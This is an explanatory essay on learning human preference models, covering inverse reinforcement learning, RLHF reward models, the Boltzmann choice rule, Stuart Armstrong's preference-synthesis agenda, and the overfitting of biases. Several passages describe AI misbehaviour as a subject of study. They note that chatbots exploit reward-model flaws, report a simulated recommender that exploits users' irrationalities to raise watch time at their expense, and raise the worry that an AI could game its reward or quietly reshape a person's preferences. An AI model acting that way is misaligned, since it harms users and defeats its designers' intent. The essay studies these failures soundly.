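# How complex a learned model of human preferences should be

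## What a preference model is and where its complexity lies

A preference model is a function or ranking, learned from data, that orders outcomes by how much a person prefers them. Designers of AI systems build such models when they cannot write down in advance what a user wants. A route planner has to trade speed against scenery, and a chatbot has to trade brevity against care. Engineers find it easier to infer the right balance from people's choices than to state it themselves. But people sometimes choose badly because they forget things, misjudge risks or settle for whatever is nearest. A designer therefore has to decide how much of a person's behaviour to treat as preference and how much to treat as error, and the complexity of the model depends heavily on that decision.

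### Preferences, rewards and planners

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparison in which a particular person ranks one thing against another. A person strictly prefers X to Y if they rank X above Y, is indifferent if they rank the two equally, and weakly prefers X to Y if they rank X at least as high as Y. Theorists usually add two conditions. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the person weakly prefers one of them to the other. Transitivity requires that anyone who weakly prefers X to Y, and Y to Z, also weakly prefers X to Z. Real people can violate both conditions. Someone may be unable to say whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. A stamp collector may prefer stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A. A dealer could then charge the collector ten cents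 for each swap to a preferred stamp, and continue indefinitely.

A reward function is a preference model that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Economists and philosophers call it a utility function. No three numbers can reproduce the stamp collector's circle of preferences, so moving from rankings to numbers already simplifies people's preferences a little. The usual justification for that step is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. If a person's preferences are complete and transitive, and meet two further conditions on how they rank gambles, then a single utility function can represent them, and rational choice amounts to maximising its expected value. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, part of a course on training language models, argues that essentially none of these conditions hold for the human judgements that developers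 collect, because people's preferences drift while they are labelling and depend on how the question is framed. Developers still use a single number because it makes optimisation tractable.

Whether a person can prefer one thing and choose another depends on what "prefer" means. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without referring to mental states. On that definition, choosing against one's own preference is close to a contradiction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists did not go that far and now mostly treat preferences as mental rankings that guide choice. On that view, a person can choose something other than what they prefer.

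*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses "planner" to mean whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill at getting what they want and all of their errors. A decomposition of the person's behaviour is a planner and a reward function that together reproduce it. The same behaviour can have very different decompositions. A losing move at chess may come from a player who wants to win but looks only two moves ahead, or from a superb player who wants to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot determine which decomposition is right, so a designer has to add a normative assumption, a premise about what counts as a preference and what counts as an error.

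Errors can be noise, which is random variation that averages out over many observations, or bias, which is a systematic departure from what the person is taken to want. The essay *bias in rationality is much worse than noise* describes a person who values a cordless keyboard at $25, with random variation of about $5 either way. Averaging a hundred such answers cuts the typical error to 50 cents. Anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a judgement, does not shrink this way. In a classic experiment, researchers asked American students whether they would buy a product at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then what they would pay. The digits strongly affected the answers. If the same digits came before every question, the average of a hundred answers from one student would still be distorted.

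### How machines learn rewards from choices

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) posed the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The analyst describes the person's situation as a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another, then searches for rewards that would explain what the person did. Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one common version, in which the algorithm guesses the weight of each feature of a route, such as its length, and computes how someone with those weights would travel. It then adjusts the weights until the computed trips match the real ones on average. An early application to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes set aside for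 testing. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Many reward functions fit the same trips, even for a perfect chooser, so every method also needs a rule for picking one.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training chatbots, starts from comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), the prompt asks who the South African president is. One system answered "Jacob Zuma". The annotator preferred another system's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. Developers then build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model,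 replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjusting the whole network until preferred responses tend to get the higher numbers. Finally, they train the chatbot to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting far from its earlier behaviour, because a chatbot trained too hard to score well will exploit flaws in the reward model. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that annotators' biases can also pass into the reward model.

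Both methods need a rule that connects rewards to choices, and the usual one is the Boltzmann model. It assumes that people choose better options more often, with random error of a set size. For a choice between A and B it gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

where r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options and β, the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the person picks the better one. Suppose A is better by one unit of reward. With β = 1 the person chooses A about 73% of the time, and with β = 4 about 98% of the time. At β = 0 every choice is a coin toss, and as β grows without limit the person always chooses the better option. Only the product of β and the reward gap enters the formula. A careless person with strong preferences and a careful person with weak ones can therefore produce identical data.

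A good justification for the formula starts with a person whose choices fall short of the best option by some average amount. Many patterns of choice fit that description. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) proves that the Boltzmann pattern is the one that adds no further assumption about how the person chooses, and that each average shortfall corresponds to exactly one value of β, with a larger β for a smaller shortfall.

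But the model cannot represent a consistent mistake. For any β above zero, it predicts that a person will choose the better option more than half the time, so someone who keeps choosing the worse option appears to prefer it. Horter and colleagues make the related point that the common practice of using one fixed β for all annotators and questions treats every error as uniform random noise. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that accurately inferring preferences and values requires richer models of human limitations.

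### Where complexity can enter

Suppose a person drives long distances because they fear flying, and on twenty trips of about 1,000 miles each, they drove nineteen times and flew once. USAFacts' *Is flying safer than driving?* reports that in the United States in 2023, air travel caused 0.003 deaths per 100 million passenger miles, and car and truck travel caused 0.53. At those rates, each drive carried a risk of death of about five in a million, compared with about three in a hundred million for a flight of the same distance. A designer modeling this person can add complexity in three places.

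The most basic choice is how finely to describe outcomes. A coarse description of a trip might list the risk of death, the cost and the hours taken. A finer one would add the means of transport, the turbulence and the time spent in a sealed cabin. If the description doesn't distinguish flying from other travel, the model can't represent a preference against flying, however much data it has. Economists had a similar problem when they treated preferences as rankings of goods. Whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether they want to heat a room or build a shelter, and a list of goods doesn't include that purpose. In a reward model, the description is the list of numbers that the underlying language model computes for each prompt and response. Liu and colleagues give its length as 768 for the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and 12,288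 for the larger GPT-3.

Once the description is fixed, the designer still has to decide how flexible the reward function should be. The simplest is a weighted sum, in which every hour in the air counts against a trip by the same amount. A neural network could learn that this person dreads a night flight over the sea but hardly minds a short flight with a friend. The most flexible function has a separate adjustable number for every action in every situation. Rawat and Rust show that such a function can fit any observed behaviour perfectly if the designer sets the reward of each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it in that situation. The fit is therefore no evidence that the rewards are right, and predictions from them can fail once circumstances change. A detailed description can also be combined with a simple function, as in a weighted sum over 12,288 features.

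Finally, the planner can be simple or complex. A perfect optimiser needs no adjustable numbers, and a Boltzmann planner needs one, β. More detailed planners include specific human failings. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues on inferring a person's preferences together with planning errors, such as looking only a short way ahead or giving immediate rewards too much weight. For the driver, a designer could add a term that inflates the felt danger of vivid accidents. Each failing in the planner explains behaviour that the reward function would otherwise have to explain. This makes "a simple model" ambiguous, because a model can have a very short list of wants and an elaborate account of how the person fails to get them.

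### Three models of the same driver

In a simple model, the driver wants to arrive safely but chooses badly. The reward function contains only the risk of death, and the planner is a Boltzmann planner. Since the driver took the more dangerous option nineteen times out of twenty, and no positive β makes the worse option more likely, the best available fit is β = 0. The model then treats the trips as coin tosses, which carry no information about what the person wants, so the goal of safety comes entirely from the designer. If an assistant using this model books a flight and the person cancels it, the assistant treats the cancellation as another mistake. The model explains the behaviour poorly, because a fair coin would favour driving at least nineteen times out of twenty only about once in 50,000 attempts, so something systematic must be behind the driver's choices.

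A rich model includes flying in its description of outcomes and represents the person as wanting not to fly. The Boltzmann planner now fits well. Odds of nineteen to one correspond to a β-weighted reward gap of about 2.9 in favour of driving. The assistant plans the drive and books a motel halfway. It has no reason to mention accident rates, because on this model the person is making no mistake. If it had more control over the person's affairs, it would also steer them away from a job that involved air travel.

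A model with a separate bias keeps safety as the person's goal and attributes the fear to a planner that overrates vivid risks. By the 2023 figures, the planner must inflate the danger of flying about 180-fold relative to driving before driving seems safer. That is a large distortion, but there is evidence that people behave this way. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* examines US traffic data for the three months after the 2001 attacks. A dread risk is an unlikely event with terrible consequences. The study suggests that more Americans died on the road because they avoided flying than there were passengers killed on the four hijacked planes. Like the simple model's assistant, an assistant using this model would recommend the flight, but it would expect the person to resist. It might first show them the accident figures or suggest a short trial flight. It would also expect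 them to worry too much about other dramatic dangers.

The rich model and the separate-bias model can fit the twenty trips equally well but lead to opposite bookings. If the fear is only a misjudgement of risk, the rich model has overfitted by counting an error as a preference. If the person knows the risk figures and still hates being in an aircraft, the other two models have underfitted, because they leave out something the person cares about. Many anxious travellers probably both misjudge the risk and hate being in an aircraft. Some also wish they were not afraid. That wish is a meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences, which none of the three models can represent.

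Researchers and philosophers hold four broad views on how to model people like this driver. Some would keep quirks and even biases in the preference model, because removing them might lose something the person really values. Others would keep the model simple, because a model flexible enough to hold every quirk will also include errors and accidents. A third group would describe the biases separately, in the planner, so that the reward function holds only what the person wants. A fourth group thinks that no unbiased preference underlies the behaviour, and that designers should therefore stop building models that assume one.

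## The case for keeping quirks and biases in the model

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the proof that behaviour alone cannot separate wants from errors, would rather have a preference model that is too complex than one that is too simple. In 2019 he was a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, working out how an AI could combine everything a particular person wants into a single reward function. In *The low cost of human preference incoherence*, he says he tends to preserve people's quirks and even their biases, where many philosophers would aim for elegant simplicity. He thinks human value is fragile, so he fears losing a valid preference more than he fears treating a bias as a preference. He also doubts that the extra complexity does much harm. This second reason should interest even people who reject the first, because if keeping a mistaken bias does almost no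 harm, it hardly matters how many the designer lets in.

### Assembling a reward function from fragments

Armstrong's research agenda, published in June 2019, starts from the need for a normative assumption. He assumes that preferences reside in people's mental models, the small pictures of a situation in which they judge one outcome better than another. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he describes someone deciding whether to invite a friend to the cinema. The mental model contains the film, the person and the presence or absence of the friend. Almost everything else in the universe could change without affecting the judgement. Armstrong calls such a judgement a partial preference. *Partial preferences and models* gives another example, in which a person chooses whether to run or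 walk. Their mental model might include future health, tiredness and the looks of passers-by, or only a monster with teeth.

Armstrong treats choices and statements as evidence about these mental models, not as the preferences themselves, because people blunder and lie. People also have only a few such models in mind at once, so the AI has to draw out the rest with short hypothetical questions. Armstrong wants the questions short because a long conversation can create new preferences. Each answer also gets a weight for how strongly the person feels.

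The AI then groups similar partial preferences and generalises from them. If someone wants to see a particular film with a particular friend, the AI combines that wish with the person's other judgements about films and company to infer what they like to watch and with whom. It also has to extend these preferences to unfamiliar cases, such as whether a convincing virtual-reality version of the friend would count as company. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that he finds such cases harder to deal with than contradictions, because people have no preference yet about situations they have never considered.

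Before adding preferences together, the AI has to put them on a common scale, since multiplying a reward function by any positive number leaves its ranking of outcomes unchanged. Armstrong usually scores the best possible outcome as 1 and the average outcome as 0, though he concedes that he found no scaling rule with all the formal properties he wanted. The AI then multiplies each preference by its weight and adds them up. *Relative exchange rate between preferences* recommends basing the weights on how people actually trade one preference off against another, rather than deciding the trade-offs for them in advance.

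The choice of scale matters a good deal for quirks. *Toy model piece 2* considers 101 possible worlds, containing from 0 to 100 smiles. One preference always favours more smiles. The other is indifferent up to the 94th smile and counts against every smile after that. Armstrong's rule shrinks the general preference a hundredfold and more than doubles the narrow one, because the narrow one rarely makes a difference. On the common scale, each extra smile adds 0.02 under the general preference, while each smile past the 94th subtracts about 4.8 under the narrow one. With equal weights, the best world has exactly 94 smiles, and the general preference would need about 240 times the weight of the narrow one for a world with more smiles to be better. So a quirk can be overwhelming in the few situations it covers and still have little effect overall, in this case a loss of six smiles out of a hundred.

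Scaling and adding doesn't work well when partial preferences overlap. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, the third preference partly repeats the other two. *Full toy model for preference learning* uses a different rule here and applies it to an invented robot that sorts blue eggs ("bleggs") and red cubes ("rubes") into bins. The robot prefers a rube in the rube bin to a rube in the blegg bin, with weight 20. It also prefers the rube bin to the floor and the floor to the blegg bin, each with weight 12. No set of scores can match all three weights, because two steps of 12 make 24, not 20. The AI chooses the scores whose gaps come closest to the weights, and it counts a mismatch more heavily when the preference is stronger. With the floor at 0, the correct bin gets 10.46 and the wrong bin −10.46. The robot's preferences about bleggs are weaker, with weights of 17, 9 and 9, and the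 same calculation gives 8.60 for the correct bin.

### How meta-preferences adjust the weights

Up to this point the procedure keeps every preference, including ones the person would be glad to lose. Armstrong uses meta-preferences to remove some of these. Meta-preferences raise or lower the weights of lower-level preferences rather than changing the scores directly, and the AI then fits the scores again.

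The robot has two meta-preferences. It wants to treat rubes and bleggs symmetrically, with weight 1, and it wants only preferences about bins to matter, with weight 2. The first moves the weights for the two kinds of object towards each other, so 20 becomes 19 and 17 becomes 18. The second affects the robot's preferences about the conveyor belt that brings the objects in. The robot would rather have a rube on the floor than on the belt, with weight 2, and it dislikes objects moving along the belt, with weight 1. Subtracting 2 takes both of these weights to zero, since weights can't be negative, and the belt drops out of the reward function.

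The meta-preference also happens to remove a preference that the robot never had. The first synthesis gave a positive score to bleggs near the start of the belt, although the robot's only feeling about bleggs on the belt was that it disliked them moving along it. The AI had no comparison between bleggs on the belt and bleggs elsewhere, so it set the average score of each group to zero, which pushed some positions on the belt above zero. Armstrong notes this oddity. Without the meta-preference, it would have stayed in the model. Some of the complexity in a rich model can therefore come from the procedure that builds it, and the argument for preserving human quirks doesn't apply to that complexity.

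Armstrong's standard example of conflicting human preferences is wanting a slice of cake now versus wanting to be thin later. His default procedure doesn't favour long-term preferences over short-term ones. Many people do favour long-term preferences when they think about it, and their meta-preferences would shift the weights accordingly. But meta-preferences don't automatically prevail in Armstrong's agenda, so a vague wish to live up to some formal standard need not outweigh a strong love for a particular person.

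*Toy model 6* proposes asking people directly whether a factor should affect their decisions at all. Many people have implicit racial biases and believe it is wrong to act on them, so the AI could ask about these biases and adjust their weights. If someone keeps giving the same answer after hearing most of the relevant arguments, the AI should take it seriously. If the answer changes with the order of the evidence or the time allowed for thinking, the preference is probably weak. Even then, considered judgements prevail only in people who put great weight on their own rationality. Armstrong thinks this is right, because people don't always abandon a view when they can't find the flaw in an argument against it, and he wouldn't want them to.

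This shifts much of the decision about what counts as a bias from the designer to the person, who may not be good at it. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* is sympathetic to the project but places less trust in an AI with every added step of reasoning about preferences, since people often endorse principles that would be disastrous if a machine carried them out. A driver who says fear should never influence a decision probably doesn't mean to include the fear of walking down a dark alley. The robot's meta-preferences were safe partly because Armstrong wrote them. He invented the robot because he couldn't find a suitable agent in the machine-learning literature, so the example shows how the arithmetic works but offers little evidence about how real people's meta-preferences would affect the result.

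### Guarding against overfitting without seeking elegance

In the agenda, Armstrong wants the AI to group and generalise a person's partial preferences before adding them up, because an AI that fit them too closely could produce a result that agreed with all of them and was useless. The generalising is regularised, which means a penalty on complexity discourages the model from following every detail of the data. For instance, the robot has a tiny preference, with weight 0.001, between any two floor tiles, and the AI is supposed to notice that one tile is as good as another and ignore the difference. But Armstrong stipulates that machine learning will get this right, and he acknowledges that this part of the example would gain most from a real system.

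Armstrong also relies on broad preferences to restrain narrow ones. An AI that combined someone's views on pain, autonomy and personal growth might extrapolate from them to killing everybody. Most people have a strong preference against that, and since the synthesis includes all of a person's preferences, this one would steer the result away from it. Armstrong would still have designers check the finished reward function against a few criteria kept outside the synthesis. He also places his claim that quirks do little harm outside it. The agenda therefore lets designers tolerate more overfitting only if incoherent preferences do little harm, which the synthesis can't easily establish.

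Armstrong nevertheless wants the penalty on complexity to be very weak. His interviewer raised Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which describes how computing power has tended to beat human ingenuity in AI research. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* similarly criticizes the agenda for having too many hand-designed parts. Armstrong replied that Sutton's lesson comes from fields where researchers can check their results. Someone building an image classifier can compare its answers with the correct labels and adjust the penalty until the answers improve. Nobody has a correct copy of a person's reward function, so no amount of data could show that the penalty should be stronger. That is a good reply to Sutton, but the data couldn't show that a strong penalty should be weaker either. Armstrong favors a weak one because he believes that losing a preference is the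 greater danger.

The same belief makes Armstrong distrust reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person has refined their preferences and meta-preferences until none of them conflict. Many philosophers treat this state as an ideal, but Armstrong observes that the easiest way to reach it is to have very simple preferences or to be indifferent to everything. If people who start with very different values all end up with the same ones, he takes that as a sign that the process has discarded most of their original values.

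Armstrong illustrates the danger with an imaginary version of himself, Mahatma Armstrong, who wants to be more compassionate. Each time he becomes more compassionate, he wants to be more compassionate still. He comes to value insects as much as humans, then rocks as much as humans, and finally gets rid of humans because they damage mountains. Each version approves of the next, but the original would be horrified by the last. The story doesn't show that real people who reflect on their values end up anywhere similar, but it does explain why Armstrong wants a result that stays close to where the person began. He accepts the unpleasant consequence that a cruel person will get a cruel reward function. He would correct factual errors, but not bad values.

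### Why quirks might be cheap to satisfy

Armstrong argues by analogy with markets that complexity does little harm. Suppose a government fixes the price of bread and never revises the rule. Bakeries gradually shrink their loaves and start to sell more cake and cake-like products to customers who would have bought more expensive bread. The result is a little less efficient than a free market, but far better than if bakers and shoppers had gone on as before under the new price. To do serious damage, the government would have to keep adding rules in response, first on the size of loaves, then on their quality, then on the price of cake.

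He thinks a bias in a reward function resembles the rule that never changes. It has less force than a law, because the AI weighs it against everything else the person wants. He also expects quirks to be less coherent than ordinary preferences and to generalise poorly, so an AI can find ways to satisfy them that barely interfere with its other aims.

Armstrong concludes that large organisations, including governments, have become good at both respecting human quirks and getting around them. Most people dislike weighing one life against another, but healthcare systems do it constantly. Doctors follow rules such as the Hippocratic oath, which keep them away from the starkest choices, while their organisations make those choices through procedures that spare any one person the distress of deciding.

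He admits that some biases, such as the public's obsession with terrorism and the fear of flying, are harmful. But he blames part of the harm on governments, which have their own power struggles and worry about blame. An AI designed both to keep people alive and to respect their fear of terrorism could do better. It could put on the most spectacular and efficient displays of security, so that people felt safe, while giving deaths from terrorism as little priority over other deaths as people's preferences allowed. It might even find ways to defuse the visceral reaction that gives terrorist attacks much of their impact. A more capable AI would have more options, so satisfying a quirk would take a smaller share of its effort.

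Armstrong calls this reasoning by weak analogy, and its weakest point is the claim that quirks lack coherence.

 

Armstrong himself describes biases as highly structured in *bias in rationality is much worse than noise*. A fear of flying, for example, applies to every flight the person might take, not just one. The argument works better for isolated oddities than for the biases that psychologists have studied most.

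### Whether a system could route around values too

A commenter on *The low cost of human preference incoherence* found the bread example worrying because an AI that can work around biases can also work around genuine preferences. Armstrong replied that the AI satisfies a preference even as it works around it, and that in the terrorism case it should ultimately prevent deaths from both attacks and other causes. This didn't reassure the commenter, who thought the bread example showed a market pursuing short-term profit whatever rules anyone imposes, and that an advanced AI might pursue its own reward signal in the same way.

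Armstrong's reply answers part of the objection. In his scheme, the person's preferences are the AI's goal, whereas the price control was an outside constraint on bakers who wanted something else. An AI that has survival as a goal has no reason to look for loopholes in it. The reply also works well for broad values, which appear in many partial preferences. An AI that satisfied the letter of one of these preferences but missed its point would score badly on the others.

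Narrow values have much less protection. Bakers who sell smaller loaves at the legal price obey the rule as written, but customers who wanted affordable bread still lose something. Wanting to keep a promise to a dead friend and loving one particular view are isolated preferences that don't generalise. To an AI they look just like quirks, so it could technically satisfy them just as easily, without giving the person what they wanted. Yet these are the preferences Armstrong most fears a simple model would lose. The more easily an AI can get around a quirk, the less a person gains by having it in the model. His two reasons for a rich model therefore conflict, and his reply doesn't resolve this.

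Another commenter described someone who wants something sweet, wrongly thinks that cucumbers are sweet, and asks for one. An AI that respects this bias delivers a cucumber, and the person gets nothing sweet. Armstrong answered that a bias is more like wanting something sweet except between two and three in the afternoon. A shop could satisfy that person by stocking only sweet things and keeping the person out for that hour. But this example is easier than the commenter's, because the afternoon rule leaves the original goal intact for the other 23 hours, while the request for a cucumber replaces it entirely. Armstrong's agenda offers a better answer, since it removes or qualifies preferences that depend on false beliefs. An AI following it would notice the mistake about cucumbers and bring something sweet.

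### The fear of flying, step by step

Suppose that short questions about a 1,000-mile trip reveal three partial preferences in the driver from the previous section, to which we give illustrative weights. The driver dreads being in an aircraft (weight 6), wants to arrive the same day (weight 3), and wants the lower risk of death (weight 1). For two options, Armstrong's scaling rule gives +1 to the better option and −1 to the worse one on each preference. Driving scores 6 − 3 − 1 = 2 and flying scores −2, so the assistant plans the drive.

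Now suppose that the driver also wishes not to be afraid. As in the robot example, this meta-preference subtracts its own weight from the weight of the fear:

| Weight of the wish not to be afraid | Remaining weight of the fear | Score for driving | Score for flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | −2 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | −4 | 4 |

A mild wish doesn't change the assistant's choice, but a wish with a weight above 2 makes it switch to the flight. Armstrong discusses similar cases in the agenda. People are glad to fear touching fire, so that fear can stay. A fear of flying that the person disowns is trickier. Amusement park rides fall between the two, since few people want to be paralysed by fear on a ride, but a ride that felt perfectly safe would be dull.

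False beliefs need separate treatment. If four of the six points of fear come from a belief that airliners often crash, the agenda would remove them and leave two for the cabin, the noise and the height. Flying would then win by 2 to −2, even if the driver had no wish to change. But the assistant would have to work out how much of the fear is a mistake about risk and how much is dislike. That is much the same job as describing the bias separately, so Armstrong's rich model needs some of the same methods as a model that keeps biases separate from preferences.

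The source of the weights matters just as much. An assistant that copied the driver's actual trade-offs would see the driver choose to drive nineteen times out of twenty and give the fear a large weight. An assistant that asked questions might learn that the driver wishes not to be afraid, but give that wish a weight of 1.5 on Monday and 2.5 on Tuesday, and so book different trips. Armstrong expects such instability and thinks it is tolerable. He compares it to mixing two moral theories 45 to 55 instead of 50 to 50, which might lead a powerful AI to a very different future but shouldn't turn an acceptable future into a disaster. That seems reasonable for a single trip, since the driver could live with either booking.

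A more resourceful assistant wouldn't have to choose between the two. It could suggest an overnight train, which avoids both flying and driving, or a course for nervous flyers. The course corresponds to defusing the public's reaction to terrorism. A driver who wants to lose the fear would welcome the suggestion. But if the driver doesn't want to lose it, an assistant that quietly worked to remove the fear would be changing the person to make them easier to satisfy, and the fact that this took little effort wouldn't justify it.

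### Armstrong's later position

Gorman and Armstrong (2022) warn in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that an AI trained on human behaviour may mistake irrationalities for values and then optimise for them, an error Armstrong had been fairly relaxed about in 2019. Armstrong (2022) announced the work in *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases*, where he wrote that AIs at every level of power and alignment do better to learn preferences labelled as preferences than biases labelled as biases.

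The evidence is Gorman and Armstrong's simulation of a system that recommends one video a day from a choice of 1,000, with results averaged over 150 simulated users. Each video has five features that appeal to the user's preferences, such as its genre and storyline, and five that exploit irrationalities, such as cliff-hangers. The more closely a video matches the user on all ten, the more likely the user is to finish it. But the user benefits only from the five preference features, and a poor match on those leaves them worse off than if they had done something else. When the system knew everything about the user and aimed only to get videos watched, users finished about 77% of its videos, but their average benefit was about −2.4, where zero means spending the time on something else. When the system chose whatever the user would most prefer, users finished only about 46% of its videos, but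 their average benefit was about +3. Among the systems that aimed only to get videos watched, the one that started out knowing only the user's preferences did the least harm, and it did more harm as it learned the user's irrationalities.

This result doesn't refute the 2019 argument. The simulation's designers decided which features were irrational and gave them no value, so the simulation didn't test what happens when a person cares about a supposed irrationality. The harmful systems were also pursuing their own goal, whereas the 2019 agenda was meant to produce an AI whose goal was the person's reward function. But the result makes it harder to accept the argument that keeping quirks does little harm. An AI that puts on convincing displays of security, or defuses the fear of terrorism, needs to know in detail how people's fears work. Gorman and Armstrong consider that knowledge especially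 dangerous in any AI that isn't yet aligned, and they point out that this includes any AI whose designers are still experimenting with normative assumptions.

Armstrong still described human values as extremely complex in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview. He was then at the company Aligned AI, working on how to extend concepts sensibly to situations unlike those in which an AI learned them. He told the interviewer that there is no true essence of human value to find, and that people's values are not pieces of a single well-defined reward function. He was less committed to a particular procedure. An AI might extend people's everyday preferences first and then fit them to their meta-preferences, or begin with the meta-preferences. Armstrong said that nobody yet knew which would work better, and he thought that experiments would have to settle it.

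## The overfitting objection

A designer can easily build a reward function that explains everything a person has done by assigning, in each situation, a reward of 1 to whatever the person did and 0 to everything else. This reward function implies that the person always got what they wanted, even when they locked their keys in the car or ran for a train and missed it.

In the extreme case, a model can fit every choice a person makes. It then counts none of them as mistakes, so it represents the person as perfectly rational and puts their errors in the reward function, alongside the things they care about. That might be harmless if the model only made predictions. But an AI system that takes the reward function as its goal will try to cause those errors, and a more capable system will do so more thoroughly. If someone had locked their keys in the car, an assistant with this reward function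 would make sure the keys stayed there. The designer couldn't detect the problem from the model's fit, because a reward function this flexible fits any behaviour perfectly.

Nobody would build that lookup table on purpose, but adding flexibility gives a model more room for errors. Armstrong accepts this but claims that such errors do little harm. How serious the problem is depends on the kind of error, because people use "overfitting" to mean fitting either noise or a bias, and the usual remedies work only on noise.

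### What more data can cure

For the person who values a cordless keyboard at $25, with random variation of about $5, a model with a separate price for every day might record that the keyboard was worth $31 on Tuesday and $22 on Wednesday. This is overfitting in the ordinary statistical sense. Averaging more answers helps, and so does regularisation, which penalises every extra number in the model and so favours one price over a hundred.

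Something similar holds for the reward models behind chatbots. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of a person, so that they knew the "true" reward of every response. They trained much smaller reward models on its labels for up to 300,000 pairs of responses. They proved that the most a chatbot can gain in true reward grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, provided the developers also let the chatbot move further from its earlier behaviour. The same law holds when the labels contain Boltzmann noise, though the gains may be smaller, and it also fitted the experiments that used noisy labels.

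In the proof, each response is compared once with every other response, and its score is the share of those comparisons that it wins. As the number of responses grows, the noise averages out and the true reward of the top scorer approaches that of the best response. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the possible gain by only about 40%. The method also needs some regularisation. Aouad and colleagues recommend that the limit on the chatbot's drift grow only as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a looser limit risks letting the chatbot exploit the reward model's remaining errors. The argument assumes that labels err independently and that the better response wins more often than it loses, but a systematic bias can violate the second assumption.

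### What more data makes worse

Armstrong's keyboard example includes a simple formula for anchoring. A person who has just heard the last two digits of their social security number offers three quarters of their usual price plus a quarter of that two-digit number, with the same random variation as before. Someone who hears 20 offers about $23.75, and someone who hears 80 offers about $38.75.

A designer who ignores the digits and averages a hundred such answers will get about $31, give or take 90 cents. Ten thousand answers will narrow the margin to 9 cents, making the designer surer of a price that is $6 too high. A designer who includes the digits will learn that each extra dollar in the number adds 25 cents to the offer, and more answers will make that estimate more precise.

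Regularisation doesn't solve the problem either. A penalty on complexity might keep the digits out of the model at first. But the penalty for one extra term stays roughly constant, while the total error from leaving it out grows with every answer the model fits badly, so the term eventually comes back. The designer could keep raising the penalty, but that would also remove any real preference that affects the price no more than the digits do, such as a taste for quiet keys.

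Once the digits are in the model, the designer has to decide whether they belong in the person's preferences or in the planner. In one decomposition, the keyboard is worth $25 and the planner adds noise and a bias toward the number, while in another, the planner adds only noise and the keyboard is worth $38.75 to someone who has just heard 80. The two make identical predictions and are about equally complicated. Yet an assistant that used the second would pay $38.75 on the person's behalf. It might also mention high numbers before each purchase because, according to that model, this makes the keyboard more valuable to its owner.

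Collecting a different kind of data instead of more of the same may not help, because a new want can always explain the new choices. Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, imagines a person bidding for chocolate in an auction designed to reward honest bids. The auctioneer first mentions a random number, then describes milk chocolate as "sweet" and dark chocolate as "sour". Six combinations of biases and wants lead to exactly the same bids. For example, the person may prefer milk chocolate and have an anchoring bias, or they may be perfectly rational and enjoy naming numbers close to those they have just heard. They may also prefer dark chocolate but bid more for milk because "sweet" sounds nice, so we can't tell from the bids which chocolate they like.

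An experimenter could let the bidder choose the random number. Someone who enjoys matching numbers might pick a low one to save money, while someone with an anchoring bias might pick the price they would have bid anyway. Armstrong replies that the experiment can tell these two people apart only if the experimenter already assumes that bidders want money and would correct a bias they noticed. A system without those assumptions could explain the choice by adding another want to its model of the bidder, such as a liking for honest numbers. The assumptions are true of most people, but the system's designers have to supply them.

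The designer also can't avoid overfitting by moving all the flexibility into the planner. *training human models is an unsolved problem* warns that the more a model allows actions to depart from values, the less those actions reveal about the values. Even a fairly modest model of human bias can then produce an unintended answer. A planner with enough biases could attribute a person's real preference for quiet keys to a bias toward the word "quiet".

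### When raters share an error

Developers of reward models usually collect labels from many people, which removes errors that differ from person to person but not errors they share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply this to annotators who work under stress. Suppose rested annotators prefer a measured reply to an instantly reassuring one 60% of the time, and strained annotators do so only 40% of the time. If strained annotators supply 70% of the labels, the measured reply wins 46% of comparisons. A reward model trained on enough of these labels will score the reassuring reply higher, and ten times as many labels won't change the ranking. Checking whether annotators agree won't reveal the problem, because strain pushes them the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and they haven't measured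 the size of the effect.

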